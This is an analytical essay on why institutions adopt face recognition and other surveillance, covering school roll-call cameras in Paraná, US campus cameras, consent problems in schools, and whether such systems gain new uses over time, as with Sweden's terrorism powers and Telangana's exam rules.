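An institution can sometimes write the rule it later follows. ANPD asked Paraná's education department which legal ground it relied on to scan pupils' faces. The department replied only that its own resolution of May 2023 had made the system permanent. Teachers complied because the department required schools to use the camera, but that doesn't explain why the department wanted it.

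### Olho Vivo and the roll call

Paraná has also tried to buy a much bigger system for security. Its Olho Vivo ("watchful eye") programme uses cameras in several towns, and in 2026 the state invited bids for an expansion worth almost 581 million reais, or about 50 reais per resident. The new system would recognise faces, read number plates and combine municipal, state and federal databases.

The state's audit court suspended the tender in April 2026, according to JML Grupo's *TCE-PR suspende pregão de R$ 581 mi por riscos e irregularidades* (2026), a report published on a procurement website. The court's inspectors found that the state had not properly justified its need for the system and had weak controls on sensitive data. They also found signs that the state would pay up to 925 per cent more than a similar project had cost. They worried that the software might flag people who stayed too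 long in one place, and that nobody would review false matches. The suspension did not affect the cameras already running.

One state government has used both routes, citing efficiency to scan faces in classrooms and security to scan them in the street. The security project is far more ambitious, but it also met a stronger check because a contract of that size attracts auditors. The roll-call cameras were already in use across the state's schools when the security tender ran into trouble. A small efficiency project with a modest budget may get less scrutiny, even when it covers children.

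### Cameras against school shootings

In the United States, companies sold face recognition to schools as protection against shootings. In February 2018, a former pupil killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. By July, the streaming company RealNetworks was offering its face recognition software to every American school for free, according to *Facial-Recognition Systems Pitched as School-Safety Solutions, Raising Alarms* (Herold, 2018). The school district in Lockport, New York, had already decided to spend more than $4 million of state bond money on a system.

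Peter Trepp, the head of a rival company, FaceFirst, called Parkland "tailor-made for face recognition", since the killer was an expelled pupil whom the school knew to be dangerous. The software could have alerted staff when he arrived, but it could have helped only if the school had put him on its list, a camera had caught his face and staff had been able to act before he fired. Most school attackers, as the school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump pointed out, already have a legitimate reason to be in the building, so a system that lets in everyone who belongs there would let them in too.

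Schools soon saw other uses for face recognition. The superintendent of Depew, near Lockport, was considering it and told a local newspaper that he could use it to follow a pupil who had broken the rules and see whom the pupil had met during the day. He had this use in mind before buying anything, and its purpose was discipline rather than protection from gunmen.

A private school in Seattle first controlled its entrance for security, then automated it for convenience. It had installed a locked gate and a camera because the neighbourhood was getting busier, and RealNetworks added software that recognised staff and parents. At first the software only alerted an employee to a match, and the employee opened the gate. Over a couple of months the school came to trust the software and like the convenience, and it let the software open the gate itself. Nearly all the staff signed up, as did the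 families of about a third of the 325 pupils.

Joining was optional there, so it is better evidence of acceptance than a compulsory scan, but it is still ambiguous. Two-thirds of families did not join, perhaps because they objected or because they rarely came to the gate during the school day. The gate offered both safety and convenience, so nobody can tell which persuaded the third who joined.

A researcher could separate the two by describing the same camera to two random groups, telling one that it saves time and the other that it prevents attacks. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion roughly evenly split, a difference of less than about 4.4 percentage points could be chance. The survey would measure opinions about an imaginary camera, which people may accept more readily than a real one. The French experiment used real cameras, but the committee found that the public was not well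 enough informed about them and had sent in very few comments, so the lack of comments is weak evidence of whether people agreed.

### What a count would miss

A list of controversies, like Privacy International's map of face recognition in schools, can miss systems that nobody disputes. Suppose a country has 100 intrusive systems, 80 introduced for convenience and 20 for security. If campaigners notice half of the security systems but only a tenth of the others, their list will have ten security systems and eight convenience systems, which puts security's share at 56 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. If the authorities keep most security systems secret, so that campaigners notice only one of the 20, the list will have one security system and eight convenience systems, and security's share will fall to 11 per cent.

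Government paperwork avoids some of these problems but creates others:

- Tenders give a date, a price and usually a purpose, and they can expose systems that nobody announced. But a tender-based count would miss software that a company gives away, as RealNetworks did.
- Laws record a reason that parliament debated. They leave out systems that institutions run without legal permission, such as the software that French supermarkets use to detect suspicious movements. La Quadrature du Net says many shops have it even though France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority consider it illegal.
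- Replies to official questions depend on the willingness of institutions to answer. ANPD noted in September 2024 that Paraná had not sent the documents it had asked for, and it got the last answers only in July 2025, after several more requests.
- Intelligence agencies reveal least. Schneier reports that secret court rulings had extended the US National Security Agency's eavesdropping powers to suspected espionage, cyberattacks and nuclear proliferation.

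Official vocabulary can also bias a count. The French committee notes that a 2011 law replaced the word "vidéosurveillance" with "vidéoprotection" throughout French legislation, because the government wanted to stress that cameras protect people. A researcher who classified French cameras by the law's wording would count them all as protective.

Even with a complete list, the answer would depend on whether we counted systems or people. If 60 schools with 500 pupils each scanned faces to save time, and one security network covered a city of a million people, convenience would account for 98 per cent of the systems but security would account for 97 per cent of the people.

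Weighting each person by how intrusive the system is could change the result again, because security systems are not always the more intrusive ones. The Paraná roll call serves an ordinary purpose but records the name of every child present, while the French software, which was meant to prevent terrorism, identifies nobody. But in the imaginary country, each school scan would have to be more than 33 times as intrusive as the city cameras for the schools to outweigh them.

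### Where each reason leads

| Setting | Leading stated reasons | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian schools | Taking attendance, often combined with security or truancy control | Fair: InternetLab's tally of 15 projects, which missed at least one large system |
| American schools | Protection from attackers and control of entry | Weak: a few cases, mostly from 2018 |
| Workplaces | Mixed: easier clocking in, fraud, safety and output | Weak: the surveys count tools, not the reasons for them |
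| Exams at home | Preventing cheating, and the pandemic | Fair: universities' own defences of their systems |
| Streets, stations and stadiums | Security, often with a law or legal duty behind it | Good for the reason, poor for the number of systems |

Security probably accounts for more of the people covered than convenience does, because street cameras and plate readers record everyone who passes. It probably also accounts for more of the most severe systems, such as mass interception. Convenience could more plausibly account for a larger number of systems, since there are many schools and employers and each can buy its own. Nobody has shown that it does, and the Brazilian tally suggests that many of the school systems would count under both.

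Security and efficiency can also support each other as reasons for adopting a system. The gate camera in Seattle was paid for on security grounds, and people came to rely on it because it was convenient. France justified its law on security grounds, while the software's most practical use was helping a handful of operators watch thousands of cameras. Asking only which reason came first would miss how much the other contributed in each case.

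## Why are small gains so easily approved?

Auditors suspended Paraná's large security project but not its camera roll call. Small gains are approved more easily partly because few people have to approve them, and the drawbacks rarely affect those people. Sometimes nobody has to approve anything, because the feature is part of software or cameras the institution already owns. People may also agree only because refusing is difficult. In all these cases, a lack of objections is weak evidence that a system is harmless.

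### An ordinary purchase

San Diego State University installed more than 1,300 cameras for just over $1.3 million, according to University Herald's *Outrage Erupts in San Diego State University* (2026). University police led the upgrade and finished it in 2024. More than 330 of the cameras are in student housing. The manufacturer, Avigilon, sells cameras that can recognise faces, read number plates and analyse behaviour. The university calls the work part of a normal campus update, according to 10News' *What to know about AI-enabled security cameras at SDSU*. Students protested in 2026, after the student newspaper obtained documents about the upgrade.

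An upgrade like this is easy to approve because the university decided long ago to have cameras and now only has to choose which ones to buy. A head teacher choosing an attendance app or an IT manager renewing a software licence is in a similar position. Even a $1.3 million upgrade looks like a routine expense at $1,000 a camera.

If routine purchasing explains the easy approval, an institution should meet more opposition when it proposes monitoring as a written policy. The University of Kentucky offers a rough comparison. In autumn 2026 it was piloting face scanners at the doors of student residences. It had also published a draft regulation that would expand its authority to monitor its technology and Wi-Fi networks and would restrict some political activity. The free-speech group FIRE claimed that the draft violated the First Amendment, and the university extended the comment period (James,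 2026, *UK extends comment period on draft technology policy*). In December, Governor Andy Beshear called the proposal unconstitutional (Czar, 2026, *Governor Beshear calls proposed UK tech policy unconstitutional, raises free speech concerns*).

Limits on political activity would have provoked opposition however the university had introduced them, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But Carnegie Mellon University had a similar experience with face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *‘Never mind’ — Carnegie Mellon after floating facial recognition policy*, it drafted rules for police use of the technology in criminal investigations, then decided against using it after hearing from the campus. The draft let people object before the university had bought any cameras.

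Decisions by junior managers are not necessary for easy approval, however. Paraná's education department chose the camera roll call for the whole state.

### Who saves and who pays

Alcatraz, the company that makes Kentucky's scanners, estimates in *9 ways universities use facial authentication to eliminate campus security risks* (2026) that a typical campus of 20,000 students replaces about 4,000 lost or stolen cards a year, at a cost of more than $200,000, or about $10 a student. Suppose, for illustration, that each student would pay $12 a year to stay out of a face database. The students' total loss would be $240,000, more than the university would save. But few students would spend an evening at a meeting over $12, while the office that pays for the cards would have $200,000 at stake.

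Kentucky's pilot cannot yet save that money. Residents still need their cards for the front desk and their own rooms, so the university has to replace lost ones. The university would get the full saving only if it abolished the card, which would make the scan compulsory.

At Cleveland State and in Paraná, the people who decided to use scans did not have to undergo them. At Cleveland State, the decision was up to the lecturer, who saved time by requiring a room scan, while the students had to show their bedrooms. In Paraná, the department decided and the teachers were supposed to save time. People often describe this mechanism more simply, as the person who saves time making the decision, but that description fits only Cleveland State.

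If people stay quiet because a harm is spread thinly among them, they should object more when the harm to each person is large. Meta's employees did so when they feared for their passwords and jobs.

### Features that come with the product

In 2020 Microsoft added Productivity Score to Microsoft 365, the office software that many employers already used. It measured how staff used email, meetings, shared documents and chat, and a preview version showed each person's name beside their actions over 28 days. According to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*, Wolfie Christl, a researcher at Cracked Labs in Vienna, pointed out that managers could see, for example, the number of days on which an employee had sent emails. Microsoft had insisted that the product was "not a work monitoring tool" and that customers could choose who saw data about individuals.

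After a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) removed the names and said the score would cover only whole organisations. It kept the rest of the product. Bundling makes a feature easier to spread and to withdraw. An employer who had never thought of counting an individual's emails could have started without buying anything, and Microsoft could end the practice for all its customers at once.

The cameras in San Diego came with many features too. Amanda Stills, the campus police's information officer, told The Daily Aztec, the student newspaper, that before the upgrade the university might not have noticed for some time that a camera was broken or blocked. But Avigilon's proposal listed the capabilities that the university wanted, starting with AI to detect "unusual events or behaviors." The list also included gunshot detectors and a way to search footage for people's physical characteristics.

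Stills said the university does not use the cameras for behavioural tracking, profiling or face recognition, according to Times of San Diego's *Is SDSU watching?* (2026). If so, the university has owned intrusive features for two years without using them, so owning a feature does not automatically lead to switching it on. Likewise, the Serbian school cameras can recognise faces but may never be used to do so. But outsiders found the cameras in both places through purchasing records, and an administrator who later switches on a feature creates no new purchasing record.

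Adding AI to old cameras sometimes costs money. A school board in Brunswick County, North Carolina, was prepared to spend $763,000 on software that could search its recordings for something like a red shirt, according to Biometric Update's *AI surveillance in US schools becoming the safe bet*. When a board has to vote on a sum that large, it at least has a chance to reject the software.

### Consent that is hard to refuse

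Institutions often point to people's consent as evidence that a system is acceptable. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It also treats consent as unlikely to be free where one side clearly has more power, particularly if that side is a public authority. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, published in December 2026, applies this to education. School is compulsory in most countries, and parents who refuse to send a child can face prosecution. Changing schools may not help, because others nearby may belong to the same authority and use the same technology, or charge fees. Many parents cannot teach at home.

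High consent rates are therefore hard to interpret. North Ayrshire council in Scotland reported that 97 per cent of children or their parents had agreed to face scans for school lunches, but Comment Central's *The use of facial recognition in school lunch queues is too far* argues that this does not amount to approval. About a third of families signed up for the gate scan at the Seattle school, where joining was clearly optional. Much of the difference could be because parents needed the gate scan less than pupils needed lunch.

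Some schools do not ask for consent to use biometric technology. *Why schools should just say no to biometric systems*, an article by campaigners in Schools Week, reports a 2018 poll of more than 1,000 parents in England. Of those whose child's school used the technology, 38 per cent said it had offered no choice. The British regulator, the ICO, criticised a school for seeking consent from parents when most of its pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, according to *Biometric recognition technologies*, a summary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper.

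Indian parents have taken a similar dispute to court. The Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry, or APAAR, gives each pupil a lifelong number linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number. It is a record system and need not involve AI. The government presented it as voluntary and promotes it as a convenience that keeps a pupil's records together and makes it easier to change schools or transfer credits.

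In Supreme Court of India's *Abhishek Baxi v. Union of India* (2026), the parents alleged that this consent was an illusion:

- The consent form had no option to refuse and did not clearly explain how the authorities would use, keep or share the data.
- A national school board had made the number a condition of registering for its exams from 2026.
- Schools had threatened to deny admission or exam registration to children whose parents refused.
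- Some schools had said that they could lose recognition or state funding if they missed enrolment targets.

The court had not yet heard the government and made no finding on whether these allegations were true. On 20 July 2026 it extended an earlier order from Odisha to all of India. The order told the authorities to consider adding a refusal option to the form, which the judges thought essential for meaningful consent. They rejected the worry that the authorities might misuse the data of people who enrolled voluntarily, because India's data protection act already applies to that data.

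The directions do not address the alleged exam rule. If the rule exists as the parents described it, a box marked "no" would not help a pupil who needs the number to sit an exam. Comparing enrolment before and after the new form could show how many parents had wanted to refuse, provided that refusing had no consequences for their children.

Refusing is much easier at the University of Kentucky. The university's *Biometric Access*, a page of answers for students, describes a pilot at one residence, Woodland Glen IV, to test whether face scans improve safety and convenience. Taking part is voluntary, and cards and phones still open the door. The university says the system does not track where residents go or how long they stay.

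*Voluntary Until It Is Not* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a Lexington Herald-Leader report that the same technology is compulsory elsewhere on campus, for people entering the police department and research facilities. An employee who refuses to enrol may be unable to do their job, whereas a student who refuses at Woodland Glen IV has to take out a card.

In Reason's *Scan your face to enter your dorm?* (2026), Elizabeth Nolan Brown calls the student scheme voluntary "for now" and sees nothing wrong with the cards. Tina D'Agostin, who runs Alcatraz, responded to such doubts in a television interview by saying the scanner helps prevent tailgating, when an intruder follows a resident inside. It may do so, but it cannot stop someone with a stolen card as long as cards still open the door. The more certain benefit of the voluntary version is convenience.

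### When watching becomes cheap

MIT is spending more than $3 million on over 500 AI cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *MIT to Become Hotbed of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). Their specifications suggest they can detect loitering and crowds, and sort people by clothing colour, gender and age from up to 11 metres away.

If MIT had people do this watching instead, and each person could follow 20 screens, it would need 25 people at any moment, or 219,000 hours of work a year. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $4.4 million a year, while $3 million spread over five years is $600,000 a year. A university that would not pay $4.4 million for this information might well pay $600,000, so a much smaller benefit is enough to justify the purchase. The harm to the people on camera does not fall with the price, and it does not appear in the university's budget.

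Even when detection is cheap, staff still have to deal with the alerts, as the operators in Cannes found. Replacing watchers with software is not new. In 2013 the University of Kentucky was installing cameras whose software could spot unexpected movement and alert a dispatcher. "We're trying to leverage technology instead of manpower," the campus police chief, Joe Monroe, told eCampus News (2013).

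The purchases at MIT, San Diego and Brunswick County covered different equipment, so their prices cannot show whether surveillance is becoming cheaper. They make it plausible that software costs far less than paying people to do the same watching. AI has also expanded what cameras can record, from movement in 2013 to a passer-by's apparent age.

### The tyranny of small decisions

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the American economist Alfred Kahn described a more general problem, in which reasonable choices add up to a result that nobody chose. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers often preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, but the train was the one they could count on in bad weather. Each decision not to take the train was sensible for that journey, but together these decisions ended the service, and nobody had asked the travellers whether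 they wanted to lose it.

The argument carries over to surveillance if the harm depends on the number of systems. Suppose each new system is worth $5 a year to each person and does no harm alone, but each pair of systems does each person $1 of harm a year because somebody could combine their records. The sixth system adds $5 of benefit and $5 of harm, so there is no reason to go further. But an official who assesses each system separately will every time see a benefit of $5 and no harm. With 12 systems, each person gets $60 of benefit and $66 of harm, since 12 systems make 66 pairs.

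Small decisions cause this problem only when each one ignores some of its consequences. If the official counted the harm from combining each new system with the existing ones, approvals would stop at the right point. Unlike Kahn's travellers, who chose for themselves, pupils and residents mostly live with choices that officials make.

Door access at Kentucky changed in a similar way. In 2013 the university began using student cards to open most of its buildings, alongside the new cameras. The face scan in 2026 then looked like a small improvement on the card. Someone offered cameras, cards and face scans together in 2012 might have hesitated or been happy with all three.

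### When people do object

The opposing view is that people approve these systems easily because the harm is small, and object when it isn't. Microsoft gave way to objections within a week. The University of California, Los Angeles abandoned face recognition in 2020 after deciding that its limited benefits were "vastly outweighed by the concerns of the campus community", according to Biometric Update's *UCLA says it will not use CCTV facial recognition on campus*. New York State has banned face recognition in schools, as Privacy International notes.

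Many people also like the technology. In a YouGov poll that Alcatraz commissioned in September 2025, 30 per cent of American workers preferred biometric access to a badge, and 38 per cent had missed or been late for a meeting because they had lost or forgotten their badge. In the same poll, 51 per cent worried that somebody could use biometric data for surveillance without consent. Someone can reasonably hold both opinions. Alcatraz compares its scanner to unlocking a phone, but a door that opens without a card has to search the faces of everyone enrolled.

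But people can't object to what they don't know about. San Diego State finished its upgrade in 2024, and the protests came two years later, when students learned what the cameras could do. According to Times of San Diego, their housing agreements did not mention the cameras, and the handbook and website that the university cited did not mention the AI. The two years without protest are therefore weak evidence of what students thought. This case may not be typical, though, because an institution that explained its cameras to students who didn't mind them would rarely make the news.

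Woodland Glen IV could provide better evidence than either the protests or the silence, because residents know about the scanner and can easily refuse to use it. If most of them enrolled and kept using it, that would be good evidence that they thought the scanner on this one door did little harm. It would be weaker evidence about a campus where every door, library and exam used the same scan.

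## Do the uses grow afterwards?

Some systems gain new uses. The Indian state of Telangana now plans to use face-scan attendance to decide which student teachers may sit their exams, and Sweden extended surveillance powers that it had first created for a handful of suspected terrorists. Other projects closed, and nobody has followed a representative sample of systems to see which outcome is more common. There is also no good evidence that systems introduced for convenience gain more uses than those introduced for security.

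### When growth counts as creep

Most useful systems gain new uses, and people often call this innovation. Hardly anyone would complain if a school started using its attendance list to plan lunches. Koops asked why scholars use the hostile word "creep" for some of these changes. He found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it.

Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. The system has to start doing a different kind of thing, although the change looks like more of the same. According to Koops, creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge this change in kind, so a discussion that ought to happen does not. Calling a change creep is therefore partly a way of demanding that discussion.

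Suppose a school scans faces to take attendance in 20 classrooms. Adding another classroom extends the same use. Letting the police search the stored face templates gives the system a new purpose, finding suspects, though it may require only an extra login. If the school announced this change and let parents argue about it, it might still be a bad idea, but it would not be creep in Koops's sense.

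His definition is good for explaining what people object to, but hard to use for counting cases. Two researchers could agree on what the school did and disagree on whether it had admitted how much was changing. Growth in uses of any kind is easier to measure, because researchers need only list the system's uses at the start and again later.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that Koops and others treat creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so we should expect institutions to repurpose them. Collections of face templates fit this description. But systems that can take on new uses don't always do so, as San Diego State University's apparently unused camera features suggest.

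### How one step makes the next more likely

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, offers a more practical test. He says a slippery slope exists when decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. This can happen even if A does not logically require B and people could draw a clear line between them, because they may not draw it.

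His main example is whether registering guns could lead to confiscating them. He lists six ways it might and finds only two fairly plausible. A register would show the police which homes to search, and it might also give them legal grounds for searches that courts would otherwise forbid. Neither depends on anyone changing their mind about guns.

Three of his mechanisms apply to invasive automation. One, which Marx also noticed, is that the first step reduces the work needed for the second. Paraná's education department told ANPD that its data processing covered about a million pupils in 2021. Staff photograph each pupil three times to enrol them. If that takes two minutes a pupil, enrolling everyone takes about 33,000 hours. A new use that saved 10,000 hours of staff time would not justify enrolling everyone, but it would be worthwhile once the templates existed.

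Lower costs can also change the outcome of a vote. Suppose 100 voters choose between no face scans, scans for the roll call only, and scans that the police can also search.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Roll call only | No scans | Police access |
| 30 | Police access | Roll call only | No scans |
| 25 | No scans | Police access | Roll call only |
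| 15 | No scans | Roll call only | Police access |

If somebody proposed police access at the start, it would lose to no scans by 70 votes to 30. But the roll call alone would beat no scans by 60 to 40, and police access would then beat the roll call alone by 55 to 45. The 25 voters in the third row decide the result, because they dislike the database but think that if it exists it should at least catch criminals. Volokh calls their preferences "multi-peaked" because they rank both extremes above the middle. If these 25 voters ranked the options like the 15 below them, police access would fail at every stage.

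Uses can also grow because attitudes change. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people may take a rule's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. A parent who assumes someone has checked the roll-call camera may extend the same trust to a camera at the gate.

Finally, each step looks too small to fight. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, Volokh imagines a neighbour whose vote depends on whether a candidate would ban one type of rifle. People who don't expect broader bans to follow will think he is a bit extreme. A parent who fights a new attendance app risks the same reaction, especially if other parents haven't heard how such apps are later used.

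Volokh accepts that slippage often won't happen in these ways, and notes that a first step can even make the next one less likely. He also warns that people may block a useful first step only because they fear the next one. A firm limit on the next step can solve this. Some of the parents who oppose a roll-call camera might accept it if a law barred the police from the templates.

### Paraná, step by step

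Celepar, Paraná's state IT company, issued a tender for the system in 2020 that required the software to estimate each person's age and gender and to detect emotions, smiles, closed eyes, hats and moustaches. According to Israel and colleagues, the company Valid asked during the bidding whether it could leave these features out, since they weren't needed to identify a face. Celepar refused because it wanted them for future statistical analyses. This fits the AI Now essay's view better than the idea of accidental drift, since officials had asked for the extra functions before any school adopted the system.

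After the July 2021 pilot, the education department extended the roll call without a vote in the state legislature. Its resolution of May 2023 made the system permanent and compulsory for teachers, and also required schools to enrol their pupils' faces. The department said teachers used the system for 51 per cent of lessons that month, excluding lessons where it was impractical and schools whose satellite connections could not support it.

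The May 2023 resolution still allowed a manual register when the network failed, but ANPD concluded in 2026 that it made face enrolment a condition of a school place. The department had earlier told Israel and colleagues that teachers would register a pupil by hand if the family refused. Some parents who knew to ask may therefore have avoided the daily photograph, but those who just filled in the enrolment form may never have learned that they could refuse.

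The permissions parents signed were also much broader than a roll call required. One enrolment form let the department use pupils' data and images to carry out public policies and, when necessary, share them with prosecutors and the public security and health systems. When a state deputy asked about consent to face recognition in March 2023, the department pointed to an image-rights form covering "any and all" purposes, including advertising and uses that might exist in future. That October it said the form was for purposes such as social media and had nothing to do with attendance scans. Permission this broad can hide growth because the department may never have to ask parents again before adding a new use.

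The reported emotion-recognition trials are the most disputed step. Their history is easiest to follow by date:

- In late 2022 a programme run by Celepar and a university innovation hub selected three companies to develop classroom monitoring. It had asked for software that could take attendance, analyse a class's engagement and feelings from video and sound, and raise alarms about violence or harassment.
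- In January 2023 teachers at two schools said their managers had told them that a classroom camera would continuously record pupils' faces to measure performance.
- In February the department told a state deputy that it was not testing any other face recognition technology in education.
- In May its technology directorate told the researchers that it was testing software to measure pupils' attention in ten classrooms at one school, Ermelino de Leão.

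Celepar also confirmed a test there. It had connected software from a security tower outside the school, part of the state's Olho Vivo programme, to classroom cameras that schools had received for teaching. It told the researchers that the test did not work well because of the cameras' limits.

The state denies that any tool in its schools monitors pupils' emotions. In October 2023 the department said that the security software had nothing to do with emotions, and that measuring attention was a separate, mature technology already common in exam monitoring. Software can estimate whether someone is facing the board without guessing how they feel, but the programme's own request for proposals covered both attention and emotions. The department also cited the cameras that watch exam candidates to justify watching pupils in ordinary lessons, which shows how one invasive system can make another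 seem normal.

The stated reasons grew too. The tender documents mainly cited time savings and barely mentioned safety. By October 2023 the department said that face recognition in schools also served to spot unauthorised people, dangerous objects and risky behaviour. It is hard to see how a teacher's phone could do this, since it photographs a class only when the teacher takes a picture. A new reason can therefore appear without a new use, though it may make one easier to introduce later.

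Family benefits could make the roll call matter far more without any change to the software. Ramiro (2026) points out in *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition* that school attendance is a condition of Bolsa Família, which covers more than 20 million families. Suppose a pupil attends 160 of 200 school days (80 per cent) and the software misses the pupil on 9 per cent of those days. If nobody corrected the errors, the register would show about 146 days, or 73 per cent, below the programme's 75 per cent requirement.

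Teachers can correct such errors, and nobody has shown that Paraná's scans have caused a family to lose its benefit. Attendance recorded on paper would feed into the same decision. But a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would ban automatically linking algorithm-generated attendance data to benefit decisions, and would invalidate face-scan records that nobody could have reviewed.

Paraná is weaker evidence of growing uses than these steps suggest. The roll call reached more schools and became compulsory, at least on paper, and officials gave more reasons for it. But the attention tests used other cameras and software, and the link to benefits is still only a concern about what could happen. Some of the growth also reversed. By September 2023 teachers were again taking the register by hand, and the teachers' union described the scan as optional. More than 80 per cent of those the union surveyed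 thought the scan was worse than a manual roll call. In 2026 ANPD ordered the state to suspend the scan.

### Attendance that decides who sits the exam

Telangana is a clearer case. In July 2026 its government approved using face-scan attendance data to decide who may pay exam fees and sit exams, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facial Recognition Tied To Exam Eligibility*. From the 2026–27 academic year, the rule covers student teachers at government and private training colleges, but not schoolchildren.

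The attendance system already existed, so the government needed only to permit a new use of its data, which is a simple case of Volokh's cost mechanism. The education department announced the decision in a memo and told officials to act immediately. The consequences for students changed much more than the technology, because a mistake that once produced a wrong entry in a register could now keep a student out of an exam. How often this happens will depend on whether colleges correct errors before they decide who is eligible, which the department did not explain in its announcement.

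A college in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra could look much the same to a visitor. According to Gajbhiye, in *Hingoli*, the state's education department decided to enforce biometric attendance strictly for the last two years of school and to require 75 per cent attendance for exams. Pupils who prepare for competitive exams at private coaching institutes were among those worried. Officials presented the biometric check and the exam requirement together, so this is a control system from the start. A reader can tell whether a use was added later only by checking when each one was introduced.

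Other Telangana institutions have adopted face scans. The mining company Singareni introduced them for attendance in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Singareni Introduces Facial Recognition Attendance System In Kothagudem* (2026). This is the spread of the technology to another institution, not growth in the uses of one system. Spread may help to make scans seem normal, but if every new customer counted as function creep, any product that sold well would show it.

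Aadhaar, India's national identity number, is harder to classify because people expect an identity number to serve many agencies, so a new use is not always a departure from its purpose. The pupil number in the Indian Supreme Court case links to it, and Telangana's education department set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for pupils to complete a compulsory update of their Aadhaar biometrics, according to Deccan Chronicle's *School Education Dept Sets Sept 30 Deadline For Students* (2026). Each agency that uses a common number makes it easier for other agencies to match records. To measure how far Aadhaar's uses have grown, a researcher would have to check each later link against the purposes the government gave at the launch.

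### Sweden's terrorism powers

The security route has a longer record. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi traces it to a 1973 Swedish law. With a court's permission, the authorities could tap the phones of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as members of terrorist organisations but could not send home because they would be in danger there. The law usually applied to no more than three people a year.

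The limits held for a long time. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the powers to Swedish citizens and to other foreigners, but rejected the idea in 1988. Another inquiry rejected wider powers the following year, although it recognised that terrorism remained frequent.

The extensions came after the September 11 attacks and the bombings in Madrid and London. A 2007 law allowed preventive surveillance to counter terrorism and certain other crimes against national security. The government argued that this was not a major departure, because the 1973 law already existed. A 2012 law gave the police access to past phone records, including a phone's location, if these could help prevent or detect crimes that carry prison sentences of two years or more. The agencies approved their own requests until 2019, when prosecutors took over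 approval after a ruling by the EU's top court.

Naarttijärvi also describes growth that a list of uses would miss, such as the loss of safeguards, which he calls "safeguard rollbacks". When Sweden allowed the interception of international cables in 2008, it barred the police and the Security Service from directing the work. In 2013 it let them do so, but barred them from receiving intelligence connected with an ongoing criminal investigation. In 2019 it replaced that limit with a rule against using the intelligence within investigations. Each change responded to a complaint that the safeguard got in the way in practice.

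The other kind comes from better technology. In the 1960s a phone record showed which numbers someone had dialled from a landline, while a modern one can show where a person was minute by minute. Swedish lawmakers nevertheless kept reusing the old view that such records were much less sensitive than the calls themselves. The same could happen with the school photographs Celepar stores, since software written years from now might extract more from them than today's can.

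This sequence does not prove that the 1973 law caused the later ones. Most Western countries expanded surveillance after 2001, so Sweden might well have done so without it. The old law did give the government a useful argument, which is an example of the attitude mechanism operating in a legislature. But the slope was not very slippery, since the limits survived for 34 years and two official reviews, and it took a series of major attacks abroad to break them.

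### Projects that closed

The five Brazilian school projects that had ended when Tavares and colleagues studied them are weak evidence that growth isn't inevitable, because most closed before they had a working system that could have grown. Rio de Janeiro never completed its purchase, Santos ran tests but never signed a contract, and Fortaleza stopped before completing a tender worth an estimated 21 million reais. In Porto Alegre, the city government had changed, and officials had no information on whether their predecessors had gone ahead.

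Only Potirendaba clearly ran its system for some time, so these cases mostly show that a project can fail to enter a school. They provide little evidence about what happens to a system once people depend on it.

New York is a better example of a reversal because the system was already in use. The Lockport school district started using face recognition in January 2020. The New York Civil Liberties Union and parents asked a court to stop it that year. In December the state passed a law that temporarily banned the technology in schools and ordered a study of issues including its effects on privacy and its accuracy for different groups.

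Israel and colleagues report that the study, published in August 2023, found that the risks might outweigh the documented benefits. The state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned face recognition in schools the following month, citing among other things the possibility of more false matches for people of colour, women and children. The temporary ban probably made her decision easier. Schools could not enrol more pupils or find further uses during the study, so few would have had to give up much when she banned it.

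### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Researchers do not know what share of comparable invasive automated systems grow, mainly because they usually start from the cases that grew. The Danish DNA database became a case study because police found new uses for it, while a system that has only recorded attendance for ten years is unlikely to become one. Systems that close can also disappear from the records, as in Porto Alegre.

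InternetLab's list is the closest thing to a sample, but only three of its systems were fully running. Three more were at an early stage, and four places gave too little information to tell. Even if none of the three running systems had gained a new use, the true share of systems that do could be as high as 63 per cent, because at that rate there is still about a one in 20 chance that none of the three would. The list also covers only one point in time, and new uses take time to appear.

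A better sample would start with purchases. Researchers could take every tender for face recognition, staff monitoring or exam software in one country in one year, then draw systems from it at random. They would need to:

1. Write down the uses, users and safeguards that each institution announced at the start.
2. Check again after two, five and ten years, using contracts, software settings and interviews.
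3. Keep counting the systems that shrank or closed.
4. Record the extension of a system to more people separately from a new use of its data.

Such a study need not be large. If about 30 per cent of systems gained a new use, a random sample of about 80 would estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. To compare convenience systems with security systems, researchers would need about 150 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 25 per cent.

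Researchers should also report growth per year, because a short study would make systems look more stable than they are. If 3 per cent of systems gained a new use each year, about 14 per cent would have gained one after five years and 60 per cent after 30. A researcher who looked at Sweden's 1973 law in 1978, or even in 2000, would have classed it as a power that stayed within its limits.

### Does the stated reason predict growth?

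Both sides have plausible arguments. Convenience systems often start with a local decision and vaguely worded permissions, so officials can add uses by memo, as in Telangana. A security law usually names the people, places or crimes it covers. To extend it, the government has to go back to parliament, as the French government did with its Olympic software, so opponents know when the change will be debated and can contest its wording.

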